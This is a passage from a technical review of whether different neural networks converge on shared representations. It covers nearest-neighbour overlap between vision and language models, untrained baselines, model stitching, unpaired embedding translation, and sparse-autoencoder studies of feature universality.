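Most of the image and text comparisons above use 1,024 pairs. In a collection that small, an item's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and they may not be very close. If the collection contains only a few pictures of cars, a vision model and a language model will both place the other cars among any one car's nearest neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens in larger collections. When there are many cars, the nearest neighbour in the vision model may be a car photographed in the same pose, while the nearest in the language model may be a caption that mentions the same make.

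They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries but searched for their neighbours among a million Wikipedia items, and then among 15 million images and captions from the web. They removed near-duplicates, which would have produced easy matches. The table below gives the overlap between DINOv2 and a three-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model.

| Neighbours counted | Among 1,024 items | Among 15 million items |
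|---|---|---|
| The single nearest | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| The ten nearest | 0.135 | 0.008 |

The overlap stayed stable as the collection grew if the neighbours counted were always the closest 1% of items. In a collection of 15 million items, though, the closest 1% is 150,000.

A score of 0.008 is still far above the score expected by chance, which is below 0.000001 for a collection this large. Koepke and colleagues reply that beating chance is not enough, because models with the same representation would have the same neighbours at any level of detail. They also found that a larger collection does not inevitably cause such a drop. When they compared two language models or two vision models, the overlap in the larger collections stayed between 0.35 and 0.62.

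The trend with capability also depends on how many neighbours are counted. Among a million items, stronger language models no longer shared noticeably more of their ten nearest neighbours with DINOv2, but the trend returned when the researchers counted the closest 1%. This also affects the Aristotelian hypothesis, because the "local" neighbourhoods on which Gröger and colleagues found convergence were the closest 1% too, in their case of 1,024 items. In the toy case, these neighbourhoods correspond to the other animals in the group rather than to the single closest one.

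Shi and colleagues answer that the collapse is at least partly an effect of scale. An item loses a neighbour only when that neighbour falls outside its ten closest in the second model. In a larger collection, the ten closest are much nearer to the item, so a much smaller displacement is enough to push one out. Koepke and colleagues would not dispute this, because they describe the enlarged test as a finer one. The two papers mostly disagree about what to call convergence. For Koepke and colleagues, convergence to one representation requires agreement on fine detail. Shi and colleagues treat coarse and fine agreement as separate tests, and two models can pass one and fail the other.

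Another of the paper's tests is less informative. In the Wikipedia data each image has one caption, but in reality many captions fit one image and many images fit one caption. Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with up to 12 generated images for each text and 11 generated captions for each image, and found that overlap fell as they added more of either. But when one text has a dozen images, an image's nearest neighbour is often another image for the same text, while the text's nearest neighbour must be a different text. The score then falls even if the models agree well. Koepke and colleagues rightly treat this as a limitation of the score, not as evidence against convergence.

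They also checked whether the original trend has continued by testing 55 language models on the original 1,024 items. They fitted a line to the older models and used it to predict the overlap with DINOv2 of those that outperform Llama 3 70B, the strongest model in the 2024 comparison. When they measured capability by tests of science, general knowledge, logic and arithmetic, the line predicted worse than guessing the newer models' average, and overlap seemed to have levelled off. When they used two measures closer to plain text prediction, the old trend partly continued. They held the vision model fixed, though they tried four sizes of DINOv2, so overlap might still rise with better vision models.

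To find out what the models do share, Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They had Google's Gemini write captions of up to 500 words and compared the models using CKA and another score, representational similarity analysis (RSA). RSA lists the distance between every pair of items in each model and computes the rank correlation between the two lists. Because RSA depends only on the order of the distances, the kind of stretching that Shi and colleagues describe would not lower it.

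The researchers used the scores between pairs of good vision models as a yardstick. The CKA score between a vision model and a language model was 83–92% of this level, but the RSA score was only 51–58%. The two measures differ because a few broad directions dominate CKA, and just three account for 80% of its weight. When the researchers kept only those three, RSA between vision and language models was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 when they restored the rest.

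Missing information could explain part of this, since no caption describes everything in a picture. Huh and colleagues had found that longer captions increase alignment, and they suggested that the information two inputs share limits how high alignment can go. Koepke and colleagues confirmed that longer captions help, but alignment stopped improving at 100–250 words, when it was still well below the alignment between two vision models. They conclude that the models organise what they represent in different ways. I would put this less strongly, because the words Gemini adds may repeat what the caption already contains without adding the visual details that DINOv2 uses.

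Within a single ImageNet class, where the differences between images are finest, RSA between vision and language models reached 77–85% of the level among vision models. That is a higher share than for the collection as a whole, so these results also don't show agreement fading steadily with detail. Agreement on broad categories is well established, but exactly where the models disagree is less clear.

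### Untrained language models

Shuffled captions show how two networks would score if their inputs were unrelated. Untrained networks are needed to show how two networks would score if they received the same inputs but had learned nothing. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, made this comparison for language models. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions to 14 models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and compared the activations at the last position of each prompt. They then repeated the comparison with the same networks before training, when their weights were random.

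| Score | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Overlap of the five nearest neighbours | 0.592 | 0.435 |

The untrained models were more alike on both scores. A network with random weights still tends to produce similar activations for similar inputs, so two such networks will both place prompts with similar wording close together. Calibration by shuffling would not remove this effect, because both networks are responding to the same prompts.

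A high similarity score between two language models on the same text is therefore not enough to show that they learned the same thing. Showing that training produced the similarity requires comparing it with the similarity before training. The same concern applies to the stable overlap that Koepke and colleagues found between models of the same kind, since those models also received identical inputs.

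Usama and Chang go further and conclude that learning drives representations apart. The comparison with untrained models does not establish that trained models share less information about meaning. Untrained models' representations may be similar mainly because they reflect the wording and length of the prompts, while trained models' representations are similar in part because they reflect what the prompts mean. If training removes a lot of the similarity due to wording and adds some due to meaning, the score falls even though the models now share information that they previously lacked. The comparison also does not test the trend that Huh and colleagues reported, which concerns weaker and stronger trained models.

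The baseline matters less for images and captions, because the two networks receive different inputs. But captions that share words often describe similar pictures, so even an untrained language model might overlap somewhat with a good vision model. Measuring that overlap on the 1,024 Wikipedia items would show how much of the 0.16 score depends on what the language model has learned.

Usama and Chang also examined whether models with similar representations reason similarly. For each model, they looked for the earliest layer at which a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would get a problem right. CKA between models averaged 0.875 in the layers before this point and 0.274 after it. They interpret this to mean that the models encode problems similarly but solve them differently.

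That interpretation is plausible, but late layers also prepare the prediction of the next token, and different models split text into tokens differently. Some of the divergence could come from this rather than from reasoning. The 0.274 is also hard to reconcile with the same paper's CKA of 0.917 for deep layers.

Usama and Chang found that 14 models were more alike overall on hard problems than on easy ones, with a CKA of 0.897 on problems that at most four of the models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. One might expect the opposite if models become alike by representing the world correctly. However, the pattern held in only two of the four subjects. In mathematics it was reversed, at 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones, and for common sense the difference was negligible. These scores come from about 200 problems each and from models with thousands of activations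 per layer. The chance level of CKA can be high under these conditions, so the differences between the scores are more informative than how high the scores are.

A classifier trained on one model's activations to predict whether its answers were correct could do the same for another model with 66% accuracy. Always guessing the more common outcome would give 62.9%. Removing the directions that the classifier used changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of the models' answers. Usama and Chang take this as a sign that models share information about correctness that they do not use. But the classifier did only slightly better than guessing, so there may not have been much shared information to remove.

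### What the measurements support

Comparing vision and language models is most informative about natural abstraction because those networks learned from different kinds of input. The comparison provides evidence that they converge on broad categories, but not that they share a single detailed representation.

| Models compared | Well supported | Weak or unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Two vision models | More capable models have more neighbours in common, and two good models also agree on much of the fine detail | How much of the agreement training produces |
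| Two language models | High CKA and neighbour overlap on the same text | Whether training increases the similarity, given that untrained models scored higher |
| Vision and language, closest 1% of items | Overlap well above chance, which survives calibration and rose with capability up to about Llama 3 | Whether the rise continues in newer models |
| Vision and language, ten closest among millions | Very little overlap | Whether better vision models would change this |
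| Vision and language, CKA | Substantial agreement along a few broad directions | Whether CKA rises with scale once one corrects for chance |
| Video and language | Neighbour overlap above chance after calibration | How strongly it rises with capability: Gröger and colleagues found a clear trend with large video models, Koepke and colleagues only a slight one |
| Audio and language | Stable overlap among the closest 1% of items | Any rise with capability: the one test described here found none, possibly because its captions were so short |

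## Can parts or embeddings of one model be used in another?

Researchers use model stitching and embedding translation to test whether one network can use another's representations, which a high similarity score does not show. Stitching joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another. Translation converts one model's embeddings into another's, sometimes without any information about which embeddings correspond.

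### How stitching works

The researcher freezes two trained networks, a sender A and a receiver B, and puts the connecting layer s, called the stitch, between A's early layers and B's late ones. For an input x, the hybrid computes

B_late(s(A_early(x)))

The researcher then trains only s, usually on B's own task. The stitching penalty is the hybrid's error minus the intact B's error. If the penalty is zero, B's later layers work as well with A's early layers as with B's own.

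The stitch has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn the task itself and hide how little A contributed. It is usually an affine map, which multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant vector. In image networks, it typically applies the same matrix at every position.

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced stitching layers. Their receiver was AlexNet, an early image-recognition network that misclassifies 43% of the photographs in ImageNet. The senders had a similar design, but one had learned from ImageNet, one from photographs of places, and one from both. Joining the networks without a stitch gave an error above 99%, since the numbers in one network do not line up with those in the other. With a stitch, the hybrids had these errors:

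| Position of the stitch | ImageNet sender | Places sender | Sender trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| After layer 2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| After layer 3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| After layer 4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| After layer 5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

The first two layers were nearly interchangeable, whatever data the network they came from was trained on. The deeper layers of the places network worked much less well in AlexNet, which suggests that they were more specialised for their own task.

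Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used the method to test whether successful networks end up alike inside. They first stitched pairs of image networks that differed only in their random starting weights. This worked at every layer and for several designs, with a penalty of at most about 3 percentage points. They then varied the training itself:

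- **Objective.** Networks that had learned their features from ImageNet without labels fitted a network trained with labels, with a penalty of up to about 5 points.
- **Labels.** One sender had learned only to tell animals from objects. The first half of its layers still worked as well as the receiver's own in a network that sorts images into ten classes. The same was true when half of the sender's training labels were random, but not when all of them were.
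- **Amount of data.** Early layers that had learned from 25,000 images improved a network that had learned from 10,000.
- **Width.** Layers from a wider network improved a narrower one, but not the other way round.

They also stitched an untrained network into a trained one as a control. The penalty was high, especially at late layers, so the stitch was not simply learning the task on its own.

The results for data and width show that one representation can be better than another, which CKA cannot show because it gives the same score in both directions. Stitching and CKA can also give conflicting results about how similar two networks are. For a small network trained with labels and one trained without, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. One possible reason is that CKA measures everything in a representation, useful or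 not. Appending 1,000 random numbers to every activation vector would lower CKA, but a stitch could discard them.

The two measures are still related. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses the alignment of the two kernels to bound the error after stitching. Stitching is therefore more likely to succeed when the kernels are similar, though it can also succeed when they are not.

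### Stitching networks that use different information

Bansal and colleagues took successful stitching to mean that networks have essentially equivalent representations. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) argues that stitching can succeed between networks that represent very different things.

Their main experiments use MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They gave each digit its own background colour, such as red for every 0 and green for every 1. The receiver had learned from images with random colours, so it could rely only on shape. One sender had learned to classify the background colour of images with random digits. When Smith and colleagues trained the stitch on images where colour and shape agreed, the hybrid did better than the intact receiver at every layer they tried.

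The colour network had no need for shape, but its activations might still have carried some information about it. To rule this out, the researchers removed the digits altogether. They trained a sender on plain coloured patches and a receiver on greyscale digits, then trained and tested the stitch on the patches alone. The receiver had classified digits with 99% accuracy, and the hybrid classified colours with 100% accuracy at every layer. Finally, they replaced the sender with ten random vectors, one for each class, with noise added to each. This "sender" also stitched successfully, even though it had never processed an image.

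A little linear algebra makes this less surprising. Suppose that the sender's activations form ten tight clusters with centres c₁ to c₁₀, and that the receiver's late layers assign ten points t₁ to t₁₀ to the ten digits. Ten random vectors with hundreds of entries are almost certain to be linearly independent, and in that case there is always a matrix W with

W cᵢ = tᵢ for every i

The matrix exists whatever the clusters stand for, so it could also map the cluster for 0 to the point for 1, the cluster for 1 to the point for 2, and so on. Smith and colleagues tested this by stitching a network to itself with all the labels shifted by one. The stitching worked, especially at later layers. They think stitching succeeds largely because the sender's classes form well-separated clusters. Consistent with this, accuracy fell when they added more noise around the random vectors.

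In their most striking experiments, the stitch learns a task that the receiver was never trained for, which the researchers acknowledge is a departure from the usual procedure. The clusters also explain less at early layers, where a network has usually not yet separated the classes. When the researchers stitched random clusters into an ImageNet network, accuracy was below 5% at the first two of six positions and 97–100% at the other four. When they fed ImageNet photographs through an image network into one trained on birdsong, accuracy was 15–25% at the first three positions, where guessing would give 10%. Accuracy exceeded the birdsong network's own 78% only at the last position, just before the final classification.

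The objection is therefore weaker against the early-layer results of Lenc and Vedaldi and of Bansal and colleagues than against the late-layer results. It could still apply, because a cue as simple as colour is available from the first layer, and Smith and colleagues note that training the stitch for longer might have produced more successes at early layers.

### Stricter tests

Stitching can also misjudge which layers of a single network are most similar. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2022) found that stitches between layers at very different depths could reach high accuracy. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) therefore checked whether stitching at least rates each layer as most similar to itself. They trained ten convolutional networks and ten vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images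 in ten classes, and stitched each network to itself at every pair of layers. Stitching rated a layer as most similar to itself in only 64% of cases for the convolutional networks and 24% for the transformers, while CKA did so in every case.

Matching the layers of two separately trained transformers was harder still. Stitching identified the corresponding layer 10% of the time, barely more than the 8.3% expected from guessing among twelve layers. CKA identified it 35% of the time, so transformers were difficult for every method.

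To find the cause, Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to recognise the activations that normally occur at each layer of the receiver. In most cases, the detectors completely separated the stitched activations from normal ones. The stitch had produced abnormal activations that happened to lead to the right answers. Balogh and Jelasity still consider a *failed* stitch useful evidence that two representations differ in function. Smith and colleagues are more cautious about this, because a good stitch may exist even if training did not produce it.

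Balogh and Jelasity recommend training the stitch differently. In direct matching, one of two methods that *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) had compared, the stitch ignores the task and tries to reproduce the receiver's own activations. It minimises

‖s(A_early(x)) − B_early(x)‖

averaged over the inputs. Direct matching always identified a layer as most similar to itself. Between separately trained convolutional networks, it found the corresponding layer in 92.5% of cases when scored by this distance and in 66% when scored by the hybrid's accuracy. But it can be too strict, because it counts differences that the receiver's later layers would ignore.

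Direct matching also doesn't fully answer Smith and colleagues, because the stitch can still be trained on inputs whose colour and shape always agree. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, address this by asking which differences between inputs each network ignores. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the sender's activations almost match those for the original. They then train the stitch on these synthetic images, using the receiver's own responses to them as the target, and test it on ordinary images.

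With a colour sender, for example, a synthetic image might have the right background but no recognisable digit. A shape receiver's response to it would depend little on the original digit, and a stitch trained on many such responses should fail on real digits. Athanasiadis and colleagues report that their method reduces the failures Smith and colleagues found. Using it, they also found that networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause mistakes, are less similar to ordinary networks than earlier stitching had suggested. So far they have tested the method on one network design and small image collections. It is still more relevant to the natural abstraction hypothesis than ordinary stitching, because two learners that use the same summary of an input should also discard the same details.

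The test is also harder if the task has no short list of classes, because a stitch then cannot succeed just by matching a few clusters. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) stitched world models, which predict how a simulated environment will change after an action. A planner uses the predictions to choose actions, so errors can build up over several steps. Each model had a six-layer predictor on top of one of three frozen vision models: DINOv2, SigLIP (trained to match images with text) or MAE (trained to fill in hidden patches). They joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another.

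In a maze task, the hybrids succeeded in 72–90% of attempts, compared with 88–100% for the intact models. The results were more mixed in a second task, in which the environment contains a wall:

| Early layers | Late layers | Success in the wall task |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 0% |

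The intact DINOv2 and SigLIP models succeeded in 90% and 86% of attempts. Li and colleagues attribute the last two results mainly to MAE being weaker in this environment, but the intact MAE model succeeded more than half the time. So its early layers must carry enough information for its own late layers, even though the other models could not use that information after conversion.

Li and colleagues also report a "retention" score, the hybrid's success rate divided by the product of the two intact models' rates. This inflates the score for weak models. If two models each succeeded half the time, a hybrid that succeeded a quarter of the time would have perfect retention. The raw success rates show real compatibility between DINOv2 and SigLIP, but also a substantial loss. The connecting layers were small nonlinear networks, which are more flexible than the usual affine stitch. The reported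 combinations do not include an untrained sender as a control.

### Moving a single direction between models

All of these experiments use networks for images, sound or simulated environments, and they move whole layers. A learned map could also carry a single concept between language models. Researchers can steer a language model by adding a vector v to its activations, for example to make its answers more polite. Suppose that an affine map s(h) = Wh + b converts model A's activations h into model B's. Then

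s(h + v) − s(h) = Wv

so Wv is the natural candidate for the same direction in B. A researcher can add Wv to B's activations and see whether the answers become more polite.

This test is more specific than ordinary stitching because it concerns one named concept and checks whether the second model uses it. But the colour experiments suggest it could go wrong. If polite messages in the data used to fit W also tend to be long, Wv might partly represent length. The researcher would need to test Wv on short polite messages and long impolite ones, and compare its effect with that of a random vector of the same size.

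### Translating embeddings without matched examples

In ordinary stitching, researchers train the stitch with a known target for each input, either the correct label or the receiver's response to that input. In unpaired translation, the translator gets one collection of embeddings from model A and another from model B, with no information about which items correspond, so it can rely only on the structure of the two collections.

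Whether items can be matched across models without paired examples depends on how distinctive the structure is. If three items lie at distances of 3, 4 and 5 from one another in both models, only one matching preserves the distances. If twelve months are evenly spaced on a circle, 24 matchings do, because the match can start at any month and go in either direction. Choosing the right one would require uneven spacing or relations to other words, such as December being closer than June to "Christmas". Successful unpaired translation therefore shows that two models share enough structure to *identify* individual items. A similarity score does not test this, because the researcher has already paired the items.

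Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built such a translator for text embeddings, called vec2vec. Each embedding model has its own adapter, which feeds into a translator network T that all the models share. If u and v are two models' embeddings of the same text, their positions in the shared space should nearly coincide:

T(A₁(u)) ≈ T(A₂(v))

Here A₁ and A₂ are the adapters. Training cannot enforce this condition directly because there are no matching pairs. Researchers usually train unpaired translators with two indirect signals. First, a second network is trained to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and the translator is trained to make them harder to tell apart, which moves the translations towards the distribution of real embeddings. Second, the translator is penalized if translating an embedding to the other model and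 back doesn't return the original, which makes it less likely to send many different texts to the same point.

The table shows results for translating embeddings from the Granite model to two others, GTR and GTE. Optimal transport is a standard way to match two clouds of points while moving them as little as possible. The cosine similarity between two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

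| Target | Method | Cosine similarity to the correct embedding | Correct text ranked first | Average rank of the correct text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR | No real translation (naive baseline) | −0.03 | 0% | 4,169 |
| GTR | Optimal transport | 0.70 | 0% | 2,774 |
| GTR | vec2vec | 0.80 | 99% | 1.19 |
| GTE | No real translation (naive baseline) | 0.01 | 0% | 4,089 |
| GTE | Optimal transport | 0.85 | 0% | 2,680 |
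| GTE | vec2vec | 0.87 | 95% | 1.18 |

The naive baseline's ranks are about what random guessing among some 8,200 texts would give, so placing the correct text first in 95% or 99% of cases is a strong result. Cosine similarity alone would not show how much better vec2vec is than optimal transport. For GTE, vec2vec scored 0.87 and optimal transport 0.85, although vec2vec almost always found the right text and optimal transport almost never did. This can happen if a model's embeddings all point in roughly the same direction, because a vector near their average then has a high cosine similarity to all of them.

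The follow-up *mini-vec2vec* (2025) attempts the same kind of alignment with linear transformations. A linear map can only do things like rotate, stretch and flatten a space, while a flexible network can reshape it until it fits another. For this reason, Ramidi and Scharp argue in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) that if a simple linear map is enough, the two spaces must have nearly the same structure.

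Text embedding models are relatively easy to match because they all learned from text, but matching images with words is harder. Ramidi and Scharp describe work by Schnaus and colleagues, who matched ten categories between vision and language models using only the similarities within each model. With so few categories, they could check every possible matching, and the best one was entirely correct in some cases. A classifier built on the same idea, without any labelled images, reached 51.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for guessing.

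A few known word-image pairs help considerably in matching new ones. In a study by Aho and colleagues, also described by Ramidi and Scharp, a program took two new words and two new images and chose between the two possible pairings. It did this by comparing each new item with concepts whose word and image were already paired. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known concepts and about 90% with 83.

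These results fit the similarity scores. Vision and language models agree on broad categories, which is enough to match ten classes, but picking one text out of thousands requires finer agreement.

### Which concepts match, and for which inputs

A perfect translation between two models does not show which concepts they share. A stitch or an embedding translator could work perfectly between the two models of a gear that differ only by a rotation of their axes, although only one has separate concepts of speed and temperature.

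A map can also work on familiar inputs and fail on new ones. In the colour experiment, the researchers trained and tested the stitch on images where a red background always came with a 0. If the hybrid were then shown a 3 on a red background, it might well answer 0, even if it had classified every original test image correctly. The intact receiver would answer 3.

The guarantee for natural latents can similarly fail when two agents disagree about rare cases, even if their predictions almost always agree. Such cases barely affect average accuracy, which makes it a poor guide to them. To rely on a translated concept, a researcher would have to fit the map on one kind of input and test it on another, in which properties that usually occur together occur separately.

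## Do different networks learn the same features and algorithms?

Feature universality, the claim that different networks learn the same features, is stronger than the claim that their representations have a similar geometry. As in the gear example, two networks can have perfectly matching geometry even though only one has separate axes for speed and temperature. Feature universality also requires the networks to divide the information in the same way.

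In an early test, *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained several image networks and asked whether individual features recurred between them, or only groups of features that span similar low-dimensional spaces. They tried matching neurons one to one, one to many and many to many. According to *Agent Embeddings* (2018), the networks reliably learned edge detectors in their early layers, but more semantic features sometimes differed. In 2020, Olah and colleagues made universality one of three central claims about what goes on inside neural networks, but called their evidence for it anecdotal.

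### Matching neurons

Comparing single neurons is the most direct test. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights, computing the correlation between the activations of every pair of neurons over 100 million tokens of text. Only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts that consistently responded to the same inputs. These universal neurons usually had a clear interpretation, and some had recognisable functions, such as raising or lowering the model's confidence about the next token.

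Few neurons are universal, but disabling them significantly worsened the predictions of the five GPT-2 models studied in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025). The paper followed these models through training and found that universal neurons appear early and that over 80% of them remain universal at later checkpoints. *Universality* (Yao and Feucht, 2024) reports that the number of "Rosetta Neurons" in vision models rises with a model's size and performance.

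Two networks can share many features even if few of their neurons match, because a network need not devote one neuron to each feature. Suppose one network has a neuron for cats, c, and another for cars, v, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If a second network's neurons respond to c + v and c − v, their correlations with the first network's neurons are only about 0.71 in absolute value. A search for close matches would find none, although both networks track cats and cars. Language models seem to mix features like this routinely, and many of their neurons respond to several unrelated things.

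### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, which look for features among all the directions in a layer. For a vector of activations h, a sparse autoencoder computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns h into a much longer list z, for example from 768 numbers to 16,384. The function σ makes every entry positive or zero. The decoder then computes ĥ, an approximation of h, from z. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction in which that feature moves the activations. Training reduces the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² while keeping most entries of z at zero. Some autoencoders keep them at zero by penalizing the size of z, while TopK autoencoders keep only the k largest entries.

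The pressure towards sparsity leads the autoencoder to learn one set of axes rather than a rotated version of it. Most pictures contain neither a cat nor a car, and few contain both. With separate directions for cats and cars, a picture of a cat activates one feature, whereas with mixed directions it activates two, so training favors the separate ones. But researchers impose this criterion because they expect real features to be sparse. The theory of natural latents uses a different criterion, redundancy, and no theorem described so far implies that the two criteria select the same features.

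If two autoencoders are trained on the same layer of the same network, researchers can match their features by comparing the directions of their decoder columns. They usually count a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 as a match. This comparison is meaningless between different networks, because their axes don't correspond and the vectors may have different numbers of dimensions. Researchers instead give both networks the same text and pair the features whose activations rise and fall together.

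### Features shared between models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired features in this way and then tested whether the paired features were arranged similarly in both models. They discarded features that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose top tokens had no keyword in common, and cases where several features matched the same one. They compared the remaining decoder vectors using a score called SVCCA, which finds the directions along which two sets of vectors correlate best and averages those correlations. The score was 0.70 between middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.009 when they paired the features at random. Features for particular subjects, such as emotions or the calendar, also had similar arrangements in most of the tests.

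The result applies only to the features that passed the filters, typically about 20% of the pairs. RSA, which compares the distances between features, gave 0.195 for the same two Gemma layers. That is far above the random level of 0.0004, but it suggests much looser agreement than 0.70 does. The models in each pair also came from the same family. Lan and colleagues claim only that many features are similar and that a notable share are specific to one autoencoder.

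Another approach is to train one autoencoder on several models at once, as Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) did in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* with DINOv2, SigLIP and an image classifier. At each training step, they encoded one model's activations into a common set of features and used those features to reconstruct the activations of all three models. The shared features ranged from colours and textures to object parts and whole objects, and the features that the models shared most tended to matter most for reconstruction. Other features were specific to DINOv2.

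A crosscoder similarly uses one list of features f_i(x) for two models, A and B, but each model has its own decoder:

x̂_A = Σᵢ f_i(x) W_i,A  and  x̂_B = Σᵢ f_i(x) W_i,B

Feature i belongs mainly to model A if W_i,A is much longer than W_i,B, and counts as shared if their lengths are similar. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) applied this to two small language models trained separately on the same text. One was an ordinary network, and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. With their best crosscoder, they found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 specific to the ordinary network and 910 specific to the mixture of experts.

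These counts are hard to interpret. With a standard crosscoder, most shared features had nearly perpendicular directions in the two models. Chaudhari and colleagues took this as a sign that the crosscoder overstates sharing. But two networks trained from scratch have no axes in common, so even a perfectly shared feature would usually have unrelated directions in the two models. They forced some features to have the same direction in both models, which makes sense when comparing a model with a fine-tuned copy of itself but is harder to justify for networks trained from scratch.

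Crosscoders may overcount or undercount shared features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a bias in standard crosscoders towards shared features. One likely reason is that a shared feature takes up one place in a limited dictionary, while two separate features take up two. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how language changes, describes the opposite error, in which a penalty on feature size shrinks a shared feature more in one condition than in another and can make it look specific to one condition. It therefore trains a second crosscoder on data with no systematic difference between conditions, and accepts the first crosscoder's results only if the first finds at least twice as many specific features as the second.

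### The same network with different features

The most serious problem for feature universality comes from an experiment on single networks. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same layer of the same model, with the same data in the same order, so that each pair differed only in their random starting weights. They then matched the two autoencoders' features one-to-one, making the paired features as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

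The two autoencoders trained on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared only 42% of their 32,768 features. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. When the researchers trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had clear interpretations, so even an interpretable feature may not appear in another run.

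*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had earlier reported that its training runs were robust to the random seed. Paulo and Belrose attribute such results partly to smaller dictionaries and partly to the type of autoencoder, since autoencoders trained with a sparsity penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK ones did. They conclude that a dictionary of features is a useful way to divide up a network's activations, but not a complete list of the features the network really uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, states that the overlap between seeds is still often below 50%, and recommends that researchers report it whenever they evaluate an autoencoder.

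### Is the difference in the network or in the tool?

Each of Paulo and Belrose's comparisons used only one network, so their result shows that autoencoders trained on the same network can learn different features, not that networks diverge. This weakens the evidence both for and against universality. If two dictionaries for the same network share 42% of their features, then finding 40% between two networks, by the same criterion, would suggest that the networks hardly differ. But if neither network has a definite set of features, it is also unclear what it would mean for them to have the same ones.

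The choice of tool clearly matters. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a match for its decoder vector, and unstable if at most 5% did. The table compares types of autoencoder with roughly the same number of features active at a time.

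| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders explain the activations almost equally well, but TopK has nearly three times as many unstable features. Since the network is the same throughout, that difference must come from the autoencoders. With more training, TopK's share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%.

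The unstable features also contribute little to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are rarely active, and this still harmed the reconstruction much less than removing the stable ones. Unstable features are more likely to respond to word fragments or punctuation, and stable ones to phrases, grammatical roles and broader meanings.

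They think the instability arises because some features lie in a region with fewer dimensions than features, where many sets of directions work about equally well. They tested this on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 in almost every run. A feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was recoverable.

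*The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a language model that arranges words along a curve by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" to "car" to "wire". A sparse autoencoder split this curve into 23 apparently unrelated features, including words beginning with "Hor", the word "correlation" and terms for absorption. There is no reason to expect another run to split the curve in the same places, so comparing two networks' autoencoder features could miss a curve that both networks have.

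In GPT-2, the evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. The directions that best describe the unstable features in one run also describe those in other runs well. However, these features spread over the equivalent of 59–65% of the layer's dimensions, or roughly 450–500 directions, and agreement on such a large region is a much weaker finding than agreement on a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

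Their comparison with an untrained network is more decisive. When they repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable features largely disappeared, so the stability in the trained model is not simply something autoencoders produce from any activations. Automatic interpretation would not have revealed the difference, because features from the random network could also score highly.

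### One dictionary for four models

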